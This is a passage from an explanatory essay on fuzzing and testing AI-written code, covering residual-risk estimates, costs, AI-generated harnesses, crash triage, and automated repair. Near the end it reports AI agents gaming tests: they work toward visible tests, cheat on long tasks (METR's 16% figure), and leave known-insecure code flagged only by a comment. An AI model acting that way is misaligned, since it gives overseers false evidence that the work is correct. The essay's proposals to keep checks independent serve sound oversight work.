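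Watching the database might not be enough for the invoice service. A correct program could look up invoice 1042, find that it belongs to Birch and withhold it from Alder. The faulty program would make the same lookup but display the invoice, so a rule based only on lookups would flag both. For requests that read data, the tool would also have to check what Alder receives.

BACFuzz also sorts accounts by role, and Alder and Birch are both ordinary customers. It could still find the fault if it had first encountered invoice 1042 on an administrator's page rather than on Alder's. BACFuzz doesn't cover access that depends on something other than a role, such as an active subscription. The tester also has to create the accounts and fill the application with realistic data.

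API fuzzers such as EvoMaster test the interface that programs use to call a web service. They generate sequences of requests, such as creating, reading and then deleting an invoice, so they can reach code that a single request would not. Their standard checks look for server errors and responses that don't match the service's published description. Birch's invoice matches the description of an invoice, so those checks would accept it no matter who had requested it. To catch the missing access check, the fuzzer would need two accounts and a rule that neither may read the other's invoices.

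That rule takes one sentence to write, and nearly the same sentence would work for many applications. Broken access control was the largest category in Deng and colleagues' audit, so a standard test with two accounts might find a good share of what generic fuzzers miss.

### What testing can't reach

Other cases depend on decisions that nobody has written down. Suppose Alder buys Birch. The two companies have to decide whether Alder's accountants should now see Birch's invoices, and testing cannot reveal the answer.

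An AI model can often infer the intended rule when the rule is a common one. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview reliably distinguished what code was meant to do from what it did. For example, it recognised that a login function should admit only authorised users, and it found several ways to bypass such functions. But the researchers had no check for logic bugs as reliable as AddressSanitizer, which had confirmed memory errors almost perfectly. They gave no details of the logic flaws in web applications because none of the ones they had reported had been fixed yet.

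Agents can also apply common rules while writing the code. Deng and colleagues had agents redo tasks that had originally led to flaws. When the flaw came from an unstated security rule, it reappeared in 24% of runs with a short request, but in only 6% when the request added that the code should be ready for production. Across the whole experiment, however, 434 runs reproduced the original flaw, and in 90 of those the agent had recognised the risk but left the insecure code in place, often writing a warning or comment instead of fixing it. A firm could at least search automatically for such notes.

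A program can also disclose data in a way that its rules allow but its owner would not want. In one of the audited applications, an agent had written a backup feature that exported the database to files. The feature worked, but the user then published the files on GitHub along with the code. The files contained people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. The agent had assumed the user would know to leave the files out.

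Detecting a timing leak requires measuring how long a program takes to respond. In one SusVibes task, an agent rewrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. Checking a password is deliberately slow, so the secure version runs a fake check when an account has no usable password, to make the reply take about as long as usual. The agent's version replied immediately in that case. Zhao and colleagues explain that an attacker could use the difference to find out which usernames exist.

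A test can detect a leak like that if the difference is large compared with the random variation in response times. If *σ* is the standard deviation of that variation and *δ* is the difference in average times, a tester needs roughly

*n* = 8*σ*²/*δ*²

measurements of each case for the difference to reach two standard errors. If response times vary by 1 millisecond and skipping the password check saves 100 milliseconds, a few requests are enough. If the difference is only 100 nanoseconds, the tester needs 800 million requests of each kind. At a thousand requests a second, that would take more than two weeks in total. An attacker with a less noisy connection might need far fewer. Reading the code, or counting how much work the program does in each case, can reveal such a leak without any timing.

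Finally, the request itself can be wrong. One developer in Deng and colleagues' study told an agent to protect the secret API key for a paid OpenAI account with a Caesar cipher, believing this would make the key safe to store with the project's code. The cipher replaces each character with one a few places later in the alphabet, and anyone who can read the code can reverse it. The agent followed the instructions exactly, and a test that encrypted the key, decrypted it and checked that it came back unchanged would have passed.

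## What a clean fuzzing run proves, and what it costs

Suppose the firm fuzzes its logo decoder overnight and nothing fails. The decoder may be free of the faults that sanitizers detect, or the fuzzer may have missed one. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on this point: testing "shows the presence, not the absence, of bugs". But under certain conditions, a clean run limits how common the faults can be.

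### What *n* clean tests prove

Imagine a fuzzer that makes every input at random, in the same way each time. If a fraction *p* of those inputs would trigger a fault, each test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* tests miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To get a limit on *p*, we can look for the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

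The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a million clean tests, the firm can be 95% confident that at most about three in a million of the fuzzer's inputs trigger a fault. The same calculation gave the 2.6% limit on false reports about Firefox.

This limit covers all the faults that the checks can recognise, taken together, but not logic flaws such as the missing ownership check.

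A very small *p* can still mean a serious fault. With a random 32-bit padding, the division by zero in GitHub's example web server has a *p* of 1/2³². The chance that a billion tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/2³²)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.79

A 95% chance of finding the fault would take about 13 billion tests, or five months at 1,000 tests a second.

### Attackers and adaptive fuzzers

The 3/*n* limit applies only to inputs chosen the way the fuzzer chooses them. An attacker who has worked out that a padding of 4312 crashes the server will send 4312 every time. Even if the five million runs of FFmpeg's faulty line had been independent random tests, they would have shown only that fewer than about one such input in 1.7 million triggers the fault. That limit would have been correct, but it would not have helped against an attacker who builds a file with 65,536 slices.

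Ordinary customers don't choose files the way a fuzzer does either. If a popular drawing program writes an unusual header, real logos might trigger a fault much more often than mutated ones. The firm could check by running the decoder on 3,000 logos picked at random from its customers' uploads. If none failed, the failure rate on customers' logos would be below about 1 in 1,000, as long as future uploads resembled past ones.

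The rule also assumes that every test has the same chance of hitting the fault. With coverage guidance this isn't true, because each input the fuzzer adds to its corpus changes what it tries next. Suppose the faulty code comes after an image header, and a fuzzer making a million runs needs the first 990,000 to get past that header. Applying the rule to all million runs gives a limit of 3 in a million. But only the last 10,000 runs could have triggered the fault, and they support a limit of 3 in 10,000, which is a hundred times weaker.

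Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* ("greybox" here means coverage-guided). They found that estimates designed for purely random inputs systematically understate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stops when such an estimate looks low enough might need to fuzz for orders of magnitude longer.

### Estimating what the fuzzer has yet to see

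Two programs with a million clean runs each get the same 3/*n* limit, even if the fuzzer stopped finding new behaviour in one long ago and is still finding it in the other. Estimates of residual risk, the chance that further testing would reveal a fault after a clean run, account for this difference. Researchers usually state residual risk as the chance that the next input will reveal a fault.

In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme borrows a method from ecology. If an ecologist catches a thousand butterflies and has seen many of the species only once, there are probably more species to find. For a fuzzer, a "species" could be a path through the program. If *f*₁ species have turned up exactly once in *n* inputs, the chance that the next input shows a new one is roughly

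*f*₁/*n*

This is the Good-Turing estimate. It works because we can remove any one input from the run and treat it as the next one. That input would show something new only if no other input had taken the same path, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* inputs.

In an example from *STADS*, the estimate was 7 in a million after twelve hours of fuzzing and 8 in ten million after a day. A tester willing to accept one in a million could have stopped at that point. The estimate works as an upper limit on the risk of a fault because most new paths are harmless. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* teaches it as a way to quantify the risk that remains after a run has found no vulnerabilities.

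The estimate is less informative about faults on paths the fuzzer has already taken. An input that makes GitHub's web server divide by zero takes no new edge before the crash. If the fuzzer has already taken every edge many times, *f*₁ is zero and so is the estimate, even though the fault is still there. Lee and Böhme avoid a zero estimate by counting *f*₁ as at least one, so their estimate never falls below 1/*n*.

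Their main correction deals with the opposite problem. Fuzzers usually record blocks or edges instead of whole paths, and one input can reach hundreds of new blocks. In an invented example, four blocks have been reached exactly once after 99 runs, and the estimate is 0.04. The 100th run enters a long stretch of new code, which raises the count to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain a block no other run has reached. There are only three, so their estimate is 0.03.

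They tried this on eight real programs with coverage guidance switched off, so that the inputs stayed random. In one 24-hour campaign on FreeType, a font library, 59 runs reached 425 code blocks that no other run reached. When they repeated the same number of runs, 58 of the new runs reached new code. Across the eight programs, the median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's.

A better estimate of the chance of reaching new code can save a lot of computing. On the database SQLite, the actual chance fell below 1 in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The new method would have stopped the fuzzer 20 minutes after that, whereas the Good-Turing estimate was still above the threshold after 24 hours. But even the new method is very conservative as an estimate of the chance of finding a bug. On four programs containing bugs, its estimates were roughly 40 to 350 times too high.

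The estimates are less accurate with coverage guidance on, which is how most people run fuzzers. Lee and Böhme found that one correction from the 2021 work, which counts only behaviour seen since the fuzzer last added to its corpus, underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of about 2,600 on average. Another correction, which combines separate estimates for each input in the corpus, gave a result about 70 times too high. Their own version of that method was still about 33 times too high. Someone overseeing an agent should prefer overestimates, because they waste machine time, while an underestimate could lead the overseer to stop testing faulty code too early.

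All these estimates ignore code that the harness can't reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, point out that no general method can determine which code that is. A very low estimate of residual risk could therefore mean either that the fuzzer has explored the program thoroughly or that it is stuck near the program's entry point.

Some tests measure the size of a difference instead of passing or failing. A differential fuzzer might find that two password checks differ by 2 milliseconds, but a longer run might find a larger difference. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) estimates that risk using extreme value theory, which people also use to predict record floods.

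### Why each new bug costs more than the last

If the estimated risk is too high, developers can add machines, but Böhme and Falk (2020) found in *Fuzzing* that this soon becomes very expensive. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding linearly more new bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

The formula for a single fault helps to explain this. If fault *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of faults that *n* random tests find is

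*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ]

If a test has probability *pᵢ* of triggering a fault, that fault tends to appear after about 1/*pᵢ* tests. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the most common fault, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. Each time the number of tests doubles, fuzzing then finds about one more fault, so finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many tests. The pattern wouldn't hold if all the faults were equally rare, or if only one were left.

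Böhme and Falk saw roughly this pattern in more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. Each doubling of machines added about the same number of bugs, or fewer, and code coverage followed a similar pattern. They simulated thousands of machines by speeding up the clock on recorded runs, which assumes that every machine shares its discoveries instantly. Real clusters would do worse. In a small trial, 32 fuzzers that did not share discoveries scaled little better than 32 purely random ones.

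In their example, Google finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines, then rents a hundred times as many and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines for a month to find five more. This is good news for defenders, who can find on a modest budget most of what a much richer attacker could find with the same tool.

It offers no such protection against an attacker with a better tool. Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher, told Böhme and Falk that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort needed to find bugs by orders of magnitude. An AI model that reads the source code, like the one that found the FFmpeg bug, may reduce it further.

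Newer data from continuous fuzzing are compatible with the exponential growth in effort, which applies to a program that stays the same. Shirai and colleagues found that median coverage across OSS-Fuzz projects rose roughly linearly with the number of sessions, whereas coverage in a single long run would level off. But within a typical project, coverage had almost no correlation with the number of sessions (the median correlation was 0.006). The programs were also changing all the time, and new code brings new bugs that are easy to find.

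### How well coverage predicts bug finding

Bugs are rare, so engineers often judge fuzzers by coverage. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) found that fuzzers that cover more code also find more bugs. However, the rankings of fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found agreed only moderately, so the fuzzer with the best coverage might not be the best at finding bugs.

Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since revised that second finding in *In Bugs We Trust?*. They suspected that the bug counts were noisy, so they split the programs in FuzzBench, Google's benchmark for fuzzers, into random halves and ranked the fuzzers by bugs found in each half. The two rankings agreed only weakly. Coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, a benchmark with 138 known bugs put back into nine programs, coverage and bug counts predicted about equally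 well.

Coverage is therefore a sensible way to choose between fuzzers. But these studies compare fuzzers on the same programs, so they don't show how safe the invoice firm's decoder is at 80% coverage. The 2022 study also found that results after one hour did not strongly agree with results after 23 hours, so a firm that plans to fuzz for ten minutes at a time should compare fuzzers over ten minutes.

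### The cost of fuzzing 110 million pull requests

Fuzzing each of September's 110 million agent-started pull requests for *h* core-hours would keep 110 million × *h*/720 processor cores running all month, because September has 720 hours. The table compares a short run with a day-long one. It assumes 1,000 random tests per second on each core and a price of 3 cents per core-hour.

| | 10 core-minutes each | 24 core-hours each |
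|---|---|---|
| Cores running constantly | about 25,000 | about 3.7 million |
| Cost per pull request | half a cent | 72 cents |
| Cost per month | about $550,000 | about $79 million |
| Tests per pull request | 600,000 | 86 million |
| 3/*n* limit after a clean run | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 29 million |
| Chance of missing a one-in-a-million fault | 55% | almost zero |
| Chance of missing the 32-bit fault | 99.99% | 98% |

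GitHub added 4 million cores this year to cope with AI-generated code, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Fuzzing every agent's pull request for ten minutes would use less than 1% of those cores, and fuzzing each one for a full day would use more than 90%. The longer run takes 144 times as much computing, which is well worth it for a one-in-a-million fault but barely helps with the 32-bit fault.

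These are rough figures. Many pull requests change only documentation, or code that no harness reaches, and fuzzing those would be pointless. Fuzzing speeds also vary widely. Lee and Böhme measured about 20 runs a second on SQLite and 7,000 on the compression library zlib. Ten minutes on SQLite would give only about 13,000 tests. Separate builds for different sanitizers would multiply the computing time.

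The table also omits every cost except machine time. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* adds a one-time setup cost and a cost for handling each bug, then compares the total with the cost of patching vulnerabilities that fuzzing would have prevented. Machine time costs half a cent per pull request, so people's time would probably cost far more.

### Fuzzing the change

Concentrating on the code the agent changed can reduce the amount of fuzzing needed. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. They recommend fuzzers that target new or modified code, and longer sessions after large changes and soon after a project joins the service.

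A firm could begin by running its saved corpus on the new version and checking whether any input reaches the changed lines. If none does, and a short fuzzing run doesn't reach them either, more fuzzing with the same harness will probably achieve little. The firm should then record the change as untested rather than clean.

Short runs are more useful than the table suggests if the fuzzer keeps its corpus, because each run starts with the inputs that earlier runs found. Shirai and colleagues cite research showing that 15-minute sessions can find critical bugs. They also cite an industry report that recommends at least a week of fuzzing, and ideally 30 days. A project can do both, with a short run on each pull request and a long one on the merged code every month.

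The fuzzer can also stop automatically. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of ending a run when it covers fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. This avoids spending a full day on a small change, but it would also end the run before finding a fault like the division by zero.

### Giving risky code more time

Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026), in *SAFuzz*, went further and predicted which AI-written programs were likely to be faulty. They took 96 programming puzzles and worded each request in 12 ways, and a model wrote a program for each version, 1,152 in all. The puzzles' official tests showed which programs were faulty. Half of the programs trained the predictor and the other half tested the system, which works like this:

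1. A language model reads the puzzle and writes a harness that keeps inputs within the puzzle's limits. The harness checks for crashes, timeouts, number overflows, and different outputs from the same input.
2. The language model also scores the program for eight kinds of risk, such as an algorithm that is too slow. The predictor combines these scores with six measures of the code's size and complexity to estimate the probability of a fault.
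3. SAFuzz skips programs with a probability below 0.3 and divides the time among the rest in proportion. With 120 seconds for three programs rated 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, they would get 80 seconds, 40 seconds and nothing.
4. If coverage stops rising, SAFuzz moves on to the next program early.

Yang and colleagues compared it with giving every program equal time and with GreenFuzz, an earlier system that predicts risk from code measurements alone. They also tried ChatUniTest, which uses a language model to write ordinary tests with expected answers. The half of the data used for testing contained 336 faulty programs.

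| Method | Faulty programs found | Share found | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fuzzing time | 245 | 72.9% | 336.5 |
| GreenFuzz | 232 | 69.1% | 242.9 |
| SAFuzz | 226 | 67.3% | 141.3 |
| ChatUniTest alone | 163 | 48.6% | 68.6 |
| ChatUniTest, then SAFuzz | 267 | 79.5% | 148.1 |

SAFuzz cut the fuzzing time by a factor of about 1.7 compared with GreenFuzz, but found six fewer faulty programs. Adding a second kind of oracle helped much more here than fuzzing for longer. Allocating fuzzing time equally took 195 minutes longer than SAFuzz and found 19 more faulty programs, while adding ChatUniTest to SAFuzz took only 7 minutes longer and found 41 more. ChatUniTest's generated tests check the programs' answers, which the fuzzer doesn't.

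The savings may not carry over to ordinary software. Programming puzzles specify exactly what the program must do and how large its inputs can be. Half of the request wordings also called for faults, for example by requiring a number type that was too small, so 58% of the test programs were faulty. Deliberate faults like these may be easier to predict than an agent's accidental ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor currently works only on algorithmic problems and would need retraining for general code.

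The predictor also skipped 33 of the 336 faulty programs, and a firm using it would normally never learn about such mistakes. The firm could check for them by fuzzing 300 randomly chosen skipped pull requests for 24 core-hours each. If none failed, it could conclude from the 3/*n* rule, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of the skipped pull requests contained a fault that such a run would find. The rule works well here because the firm draws the sample at random. At 3 cents per core-hour, the check would cost $216.

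## Who writes the harnesses, sets the checks and sorts the crashes

A day of fuzzing costs the invoice firm 72 cents in machine time. But somebody also has to decide that the logo decoder is worth testing, write a harness for it, check that the fuzzer is still reaching new code, work out which crashes are real, and fix the faults behind them. If this takes an engineer two days at $50 an hour, it costs $800, more than a thousand times as much as the computing. Nobody could do this by hand for 110 million pull requests a month, so fuzzing can only help much with oversight if AI takes over most of these jobs.

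### Writing harnesses

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) divides a developer's work on a harness into five steps:

1. Draft the harness.
2. Fix whatever stops it from compiling.
3. Run it briefly and fix mistakes that make it crash immediately.
4. Run it for longer and find the cause of each crash.
5. Fix the vulnerabilities.

Google was using a language model for the first two steps in August 2023 and for the first four by November 2024. By then, AI-written harnesses had reached new code in 272 C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz and uncovered 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in cJSON, a library for reading data files, in a function that a human-written harness was already testing. People still had to review the model's judgements about crashes, and Google had not shown any automatic fixes.

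Newer models can plan a whole fuzzing campaign. In *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits describe asking an OpenAI model to find a dangerous class of bug in zlib, without suggesting how. The model judged that people had reviewed zlib's source too thoroughly for more reading to be useful, so it set up fuzzing instead. In one day it wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points, used existing edge-case tests to guide its choice of seed inputs, and compiled zlib with unusual options to reach code that the default build leaves out. Trail of Bits estimates that this would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The company was working with OpenAI, and outsiders can check little of its account because it withheld the harnesses and findings until zlib's maintainers could release fixes.

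Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, compared AI-written harnesses with 100 human-written ones from OSS-Fuzz. Their system, QuartetFuzz, produced a working harness in 96 cases, at an average cost of $1.65. In ten-minute runs, its harnesses and the human ones both covered an average of 17.7% of lines. Google's generator, running on the same model, produced a working harness in 64 cases, so much of the difference came from the procedure around the model. QuartetFuzz's procedure included studying how the library's functions are meant to be called and trying to break each harness before using it.

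Sheng and colleagues also tested whether a model could choose what to fuzz. Given only a description of a feature, the model picked the same function as human experts in 35 of 40 cases. This is good evidence that a model can find a feature's entry point. Deciding which features matter most is harder to automate, because it depends on the business. An analysis of the invoice service's code could show that the logo decoder handles raw memory, but not that a wrong bill would cost the firm more than a broken logo.

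### Keeping harnesses in working order

Human-written harnesses are an imperfect standard. Sheng and colleagues define a good harness by four principles. It should have no bugs of its own and call the library's functions in the required order. It should also use the public interface, so that an attacker could cause the same crash, and start at an entry point through which untrusted data reaches risky code.

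In the audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses mentioned earlier, an AI agent applied the first two principles. About 9% of the harnesses violated at least one of them. Maintainers confirmed 45 of the 53 problems it found and merged fixes for 35. In a one-minute test, repairing a harness for OpenCV, an image-processing library, raised its coverage almost elevenfold. The audit cost about $720, so a firm could afford to repeat it often.

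Harnesses also lose coverage as programs change. Görz and colleagues found that the average loss was small. But about 5% of the harnesses that kept building lost more than five percentage points within six months of their last update, often because developers had added features or input checks that the harness couldn't get past.

Görz and colleagues also measured decay by the amount of code changed, which is more relevant to agents. Average coverage began to fall slightly after about 75,000 changed lines. A small team might take years to change that much code, but Carlini's 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks. If decay depends on changes rather than time, a harness for code written that quickly could need maintenance within weeks.

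Updating harnesses seems worthwhile even when coverage barely changes. In the week after an update, fuzzers found more bugs per changed line than in the week before. Projects that updated their harnesses more often also found more bugs, though this may be because their developers were more attentive in general.

AI can do some of this monitoring. *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes fuzzlab, an experimental system from CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity response team. A language model checks for sudden drops in coverage, repeated build errors and harnesses that run without reaching anything new. It then tries to repair the problem or proposes a change. Ordinary code controls when the model is called and when a campaign ends, and CERT Polska credits these limits for the system's reliability. Such monitoring might have detected curl's year of ineffective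 fuzzing much sooner.

### Turning a model's assumptions into checks

A fuzzer also needs an oracle, and Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Augur*, had an AI agent write part of it:

1. The agent reads the project and notes which data an attacker controls and which parts of the program matter for security.
2. It examines a piece of code. If the code looks unsafe, it records a suspected bug. If the code looks safe, it writes the assumption behind that judgement into the program as an assertion.
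3. A fuzzer searches for an input that breaks the assertion. For many numerical rules, it also gets feedback on how close each input came.
4. If the fuzzer succeeds, the agent decides whether it has found a bug or whether its assumption was too strict. In the second case it revises the assertion and the fuzzer tries again.

One example comes from Little CMS, a library that converts colours between devices. It stores a pixel format and a colour space, which should have the same number of channels (red, green and blue make three). A function checks that they match, but it lets a wildcard format through without comparing the numbers. An agent reading the code would probably see the check and conclude that the numbers always match. A malicious file can declare 13 channels where the colour space has one, and the program later reads past the end of a four-byte buffer. An assertion that the numbers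 match lets a fuzzer catch the bug as soon as it produces a mismatch, without having to reach that read.

On two sets of real projects, Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than two rival systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and Atlantis, which combines fuzzers with AI agents. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found 117 bugs, 45 of them through broken assertions. Its lead over Claude Code is less clear-cut than it looks, because it came entirely from bugs beyond the 63 that the researchers already knew about. Of those 63, Code-Augur found 41 and Claude Code found 42. Code-Augur also cost about twice as much per bug, with an average audit costing $45, compared with $16 for Claude Code.

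The assertions may be more useful for oversight than the extra bugs. When an agent reads some code and reports no problems, nobody can tell what it assumed. Assertions record at least some of those assumptions, so a person can read them and a fuzzer can test them again on the next version.

Luo and colleagues show the benefit with gpsd, a program that reads data from satellite-navigation receivers. Code-Augur wrote an assertion that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184, the size of the list that stores them. After someone reported a bad read, gpsd's developers took a day to fix the loop responsible. The original input no longer caused a memory error, but it would still have broken the assertion, because about ten other parts of the program copied the number from incoming data without checking it. The developers spent four months fixing related faults. They also learned that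 one receiver reports up to 230 satellites, so the limit of 184 was wrong.

Only someone who knows about receivers, or a model that has read the right manual, can spot that kind of mistake from a fuzzer's output. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on Code-Augur, warns that an agent that misunderstands a component will write its misunderstanding into the program as a rule. It also describes the rules that models infer as fairly shallow, mostly limits on sizes and types, and argues that experts still need to set the scope of an audit.

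The system can find more than memory errors. Its 22 new findings in widely used projects included two ways to bypass the access controls of chisel, a networking tool. No sanitizer can confirm a flaw like that, so the researchers checked every finding by hand. Maintainers have fixed or confirmed 16 of the 22.

### Sorting the crashes

An overnight run can leave an engineer with 24,000 crashing inputs, according to FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File*. Most share a few causes, and perhaps a few dozen are distinct. Over three weeks in spring 2026, fuzzlab reduced more than 100,000 crashes in 50 projects to 696 distinct ones. It classed 550 as real and 141, about a fifth, as false alarms. A language model makes that judgement, so the 550 are not equivalent to maintainer-confirmed bugs.

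When AI writes the harness, false alarms often come from errors in the harness. For example, the harness might free memory too early, and the library then crashes when it tries to use that memory. AddressSanitizer correctly reports a memory error, but the fault is in the harness. Sheng and colleagues cite false-alarm rates of up to 94% for earlier harness generators. In their own campaign, the harness caused 44 of 81 crashes.

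Sheng's team, FuzzingBrain, has its system check each crash in three ways before reporting it. The system inspects the harness again along the path that led to the crash. It then reproduces the crash twice, once with the harness and once through the library's public functions. Finally, it compares the crash with the maintainers' documentation of what they count as a security problem. The second reproduction is especially useful because it doesn't use the harness.

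FuzzingBrain's *Two-Week Numbers* gives results for a campaign in which the system generated 472 harnesses for Chromium and the libraries it depends on. The table shows these results alongside those of the 23-project campaign from Sheng and colleagues' paper.

| | 23 projects | Chromium and its libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes dropped before reporting | 44 | 52 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 42 | 30 |
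| Confirmed or fixed | 29 | 16 |
| Rejected as false | 2 | 3 |
| Awaiting a decision | 11 | 11 |
| False reports, as a share of all reports | 4.8% | 10% |
| False reports, as a share of decided reports | 6.5% | 16% |

FuzzingBrain reports a false-alarm rate below 5% across all its submissions. The 16% in the last row is a fairer measure, because a report that nobody has read yet can't count as correct. Even at that rate, filtering has removed most of the noise a maintainer would otherwise face.

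People still have to define what is worth reporting. During the zlib campaign, the model found but did not report a real crash that could happen only if another program used the library in an extremely unlikely way. Trail of Bits attributes this partly to strict rules in the model's instructions, and warns that agents without such rules produce "mountains of noise".

Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-generated harnesses. Of these, 58% never answered and 10% refused. Those who replied worried mainly about false reports, which maintainers remember from earlier tools.

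### Fixing the faults

The largest public test of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams had to build systems that could find and patch vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects with no human help, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 per completed task, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* from ARPA-H, the government health-research agency.

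DARPA reported these results as 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The 86% and 68% match a total of 63, the number of challenges. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 planted flaws, which lowers the figures to 77% and 61%. Both sets of figures combine the work of all the finalists, so a firm using a single system should expect lower rates.

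The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. They produced 11 patches for the 12 in Java and none for the six in C. Six is a small sample, but most serious memory errors occur in C. The contest's accounts cover computing and model fees, so the $152 appears to exclude the time anyone would spend reviewing the patch.

Maintainers' time is already scarce. By spring 2026, FuzzingBrain had sent 103 reports to 56 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 70, but 12 of those were still waiting for someone with time to finish the fix, and another 33 reports remained unresolved. Personal contact seems to help. In Sheng and colleagues' campaign, projects that had agreed to collaborate or that the team's sponsor had chosen settled all 24 of the reports they received, while other projects had yet to decide on 11 of their 18. Trail of Bits expects the number of reports to grow, and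 has paired its engineers with more than 30 open-source projects to help fix bugs as well as find them.

A firm that owns its code can ask the agent to write the fix, which may take minutes. But someone has to review that fix as another pull request, and the gpsd case shows that a fix can't be judged only by whether it passes on the saved input.

### When one model writes the code and the checks

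AI can now do much of the work in each of these jobs. But if the same model does all of them, one misunderstanding can enter the code, the harness and the rules together. Suppose the invoice agent takes "add 20% tax" to mean that it should round the tax on each line. Its property-based test might then require the tax on an invoice to equal the sum of the rounded taxes on its lines. The code would pass even if the harness generated a billion orders. As with several programs that share an error, this agreement is weak evidence that the bill is right.

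Asking the model to check its own reasoning may not help much. Luo and colleagues point out that a second model tends to overlook the same unusual cases, so they used a fuzzer to try to break the assertions.

Tests that an agent can see have a related weakness, because the agent can work towards passing them instead of doing what the user wanted. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent could see tests of individual features. The researchers then ran held-out tests, which the agent could not see or change and which combined the same features in realistic ways. They define the gap as

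Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

A program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests, so its gap would be zero. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

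Deliberate cheating was rare in SpecBench. More often, features that worked separately failed when combined. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the study's models date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better on the same tasks. But people also tend to give better models larger programs to write, which tends to widen the gaps.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours were illegitimate because the AI cheated. A firm's tasks may differ from METR's, but anyone who accepts work on long tasks because the tests passed should expect some of those passes to be illegitimate.

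Scores can drop on held-out tests even when nobody cheats and the visible tests are extensive. Zhao and colleagues tested the C compiler written by Carlini's agents, which passes a suite of over 900 programs used to check professional compilers. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's basic tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from the compiler accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The suite that the agents had worked from contained only valid programs. Csmith also generates only valid programs, so Regehr's overnight run couldn't have found this weakness either.

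### Keeping the checks independent

The simplest defence is to hold some tests back. The firm's accountant could work out 100 invoices by hand and keep them where the agent can't read them. If the agent's code passes every visible test but only 80 of these, the gap is 20 percentage points, give or take about 8. A held-out test loses its value once the agent has seen it, so if the firm shows the agent a failing invoice to help it find the fault, the accountant has to work out another.

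Showing the agent more tests is a less dependable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task.

Random inputs save the accountant some work. A fuzzer or property-based test can generate new orders after the agent has finished, so the agent can't have prepared for them individually. If the code gets 1% of orders wrong, 500 random orders have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure. The firm still needs an oracle, such as a rule from the accountant, to tell which results are wrong. Random testing also can't rule out deliberately hidden faults.

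Using a different model for the checks gives some protection against shared blind spots. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reports that different models find different sets of vulnerabilities in the same target. But if the second model infers the rules from the first model's code, it may conclude that the firm rounds every line. It would do better to write the rules from the accountant's instructions before seeing the code. A separate human team could work in the same way but would cost more.

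Finally, the firm can keep the tests, harnesses, sanitizer settings and build instructions where the coding agent has no permission to change them, and run them on a separate machine. This prevents the agent from weakening a test to make its code pass. The agent could still read the tests, so the firm would also need held-out ones.

Locking also conflicts with maintenance, since harnesses have to change when the code does. If the coding agent can't update them, a second agent could, with a person approving each change to the locked files. The person would then review changes to the checks instead of every change to the program, which is a much smaller job as long as most pull requests don't change the checks.

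## Whether machine-run checks can replace human review

If people review only changes to the checks, the program itself may go unread. The loss to a firm depends partly on how many faults its reviewers would have found.

### What reviewers find

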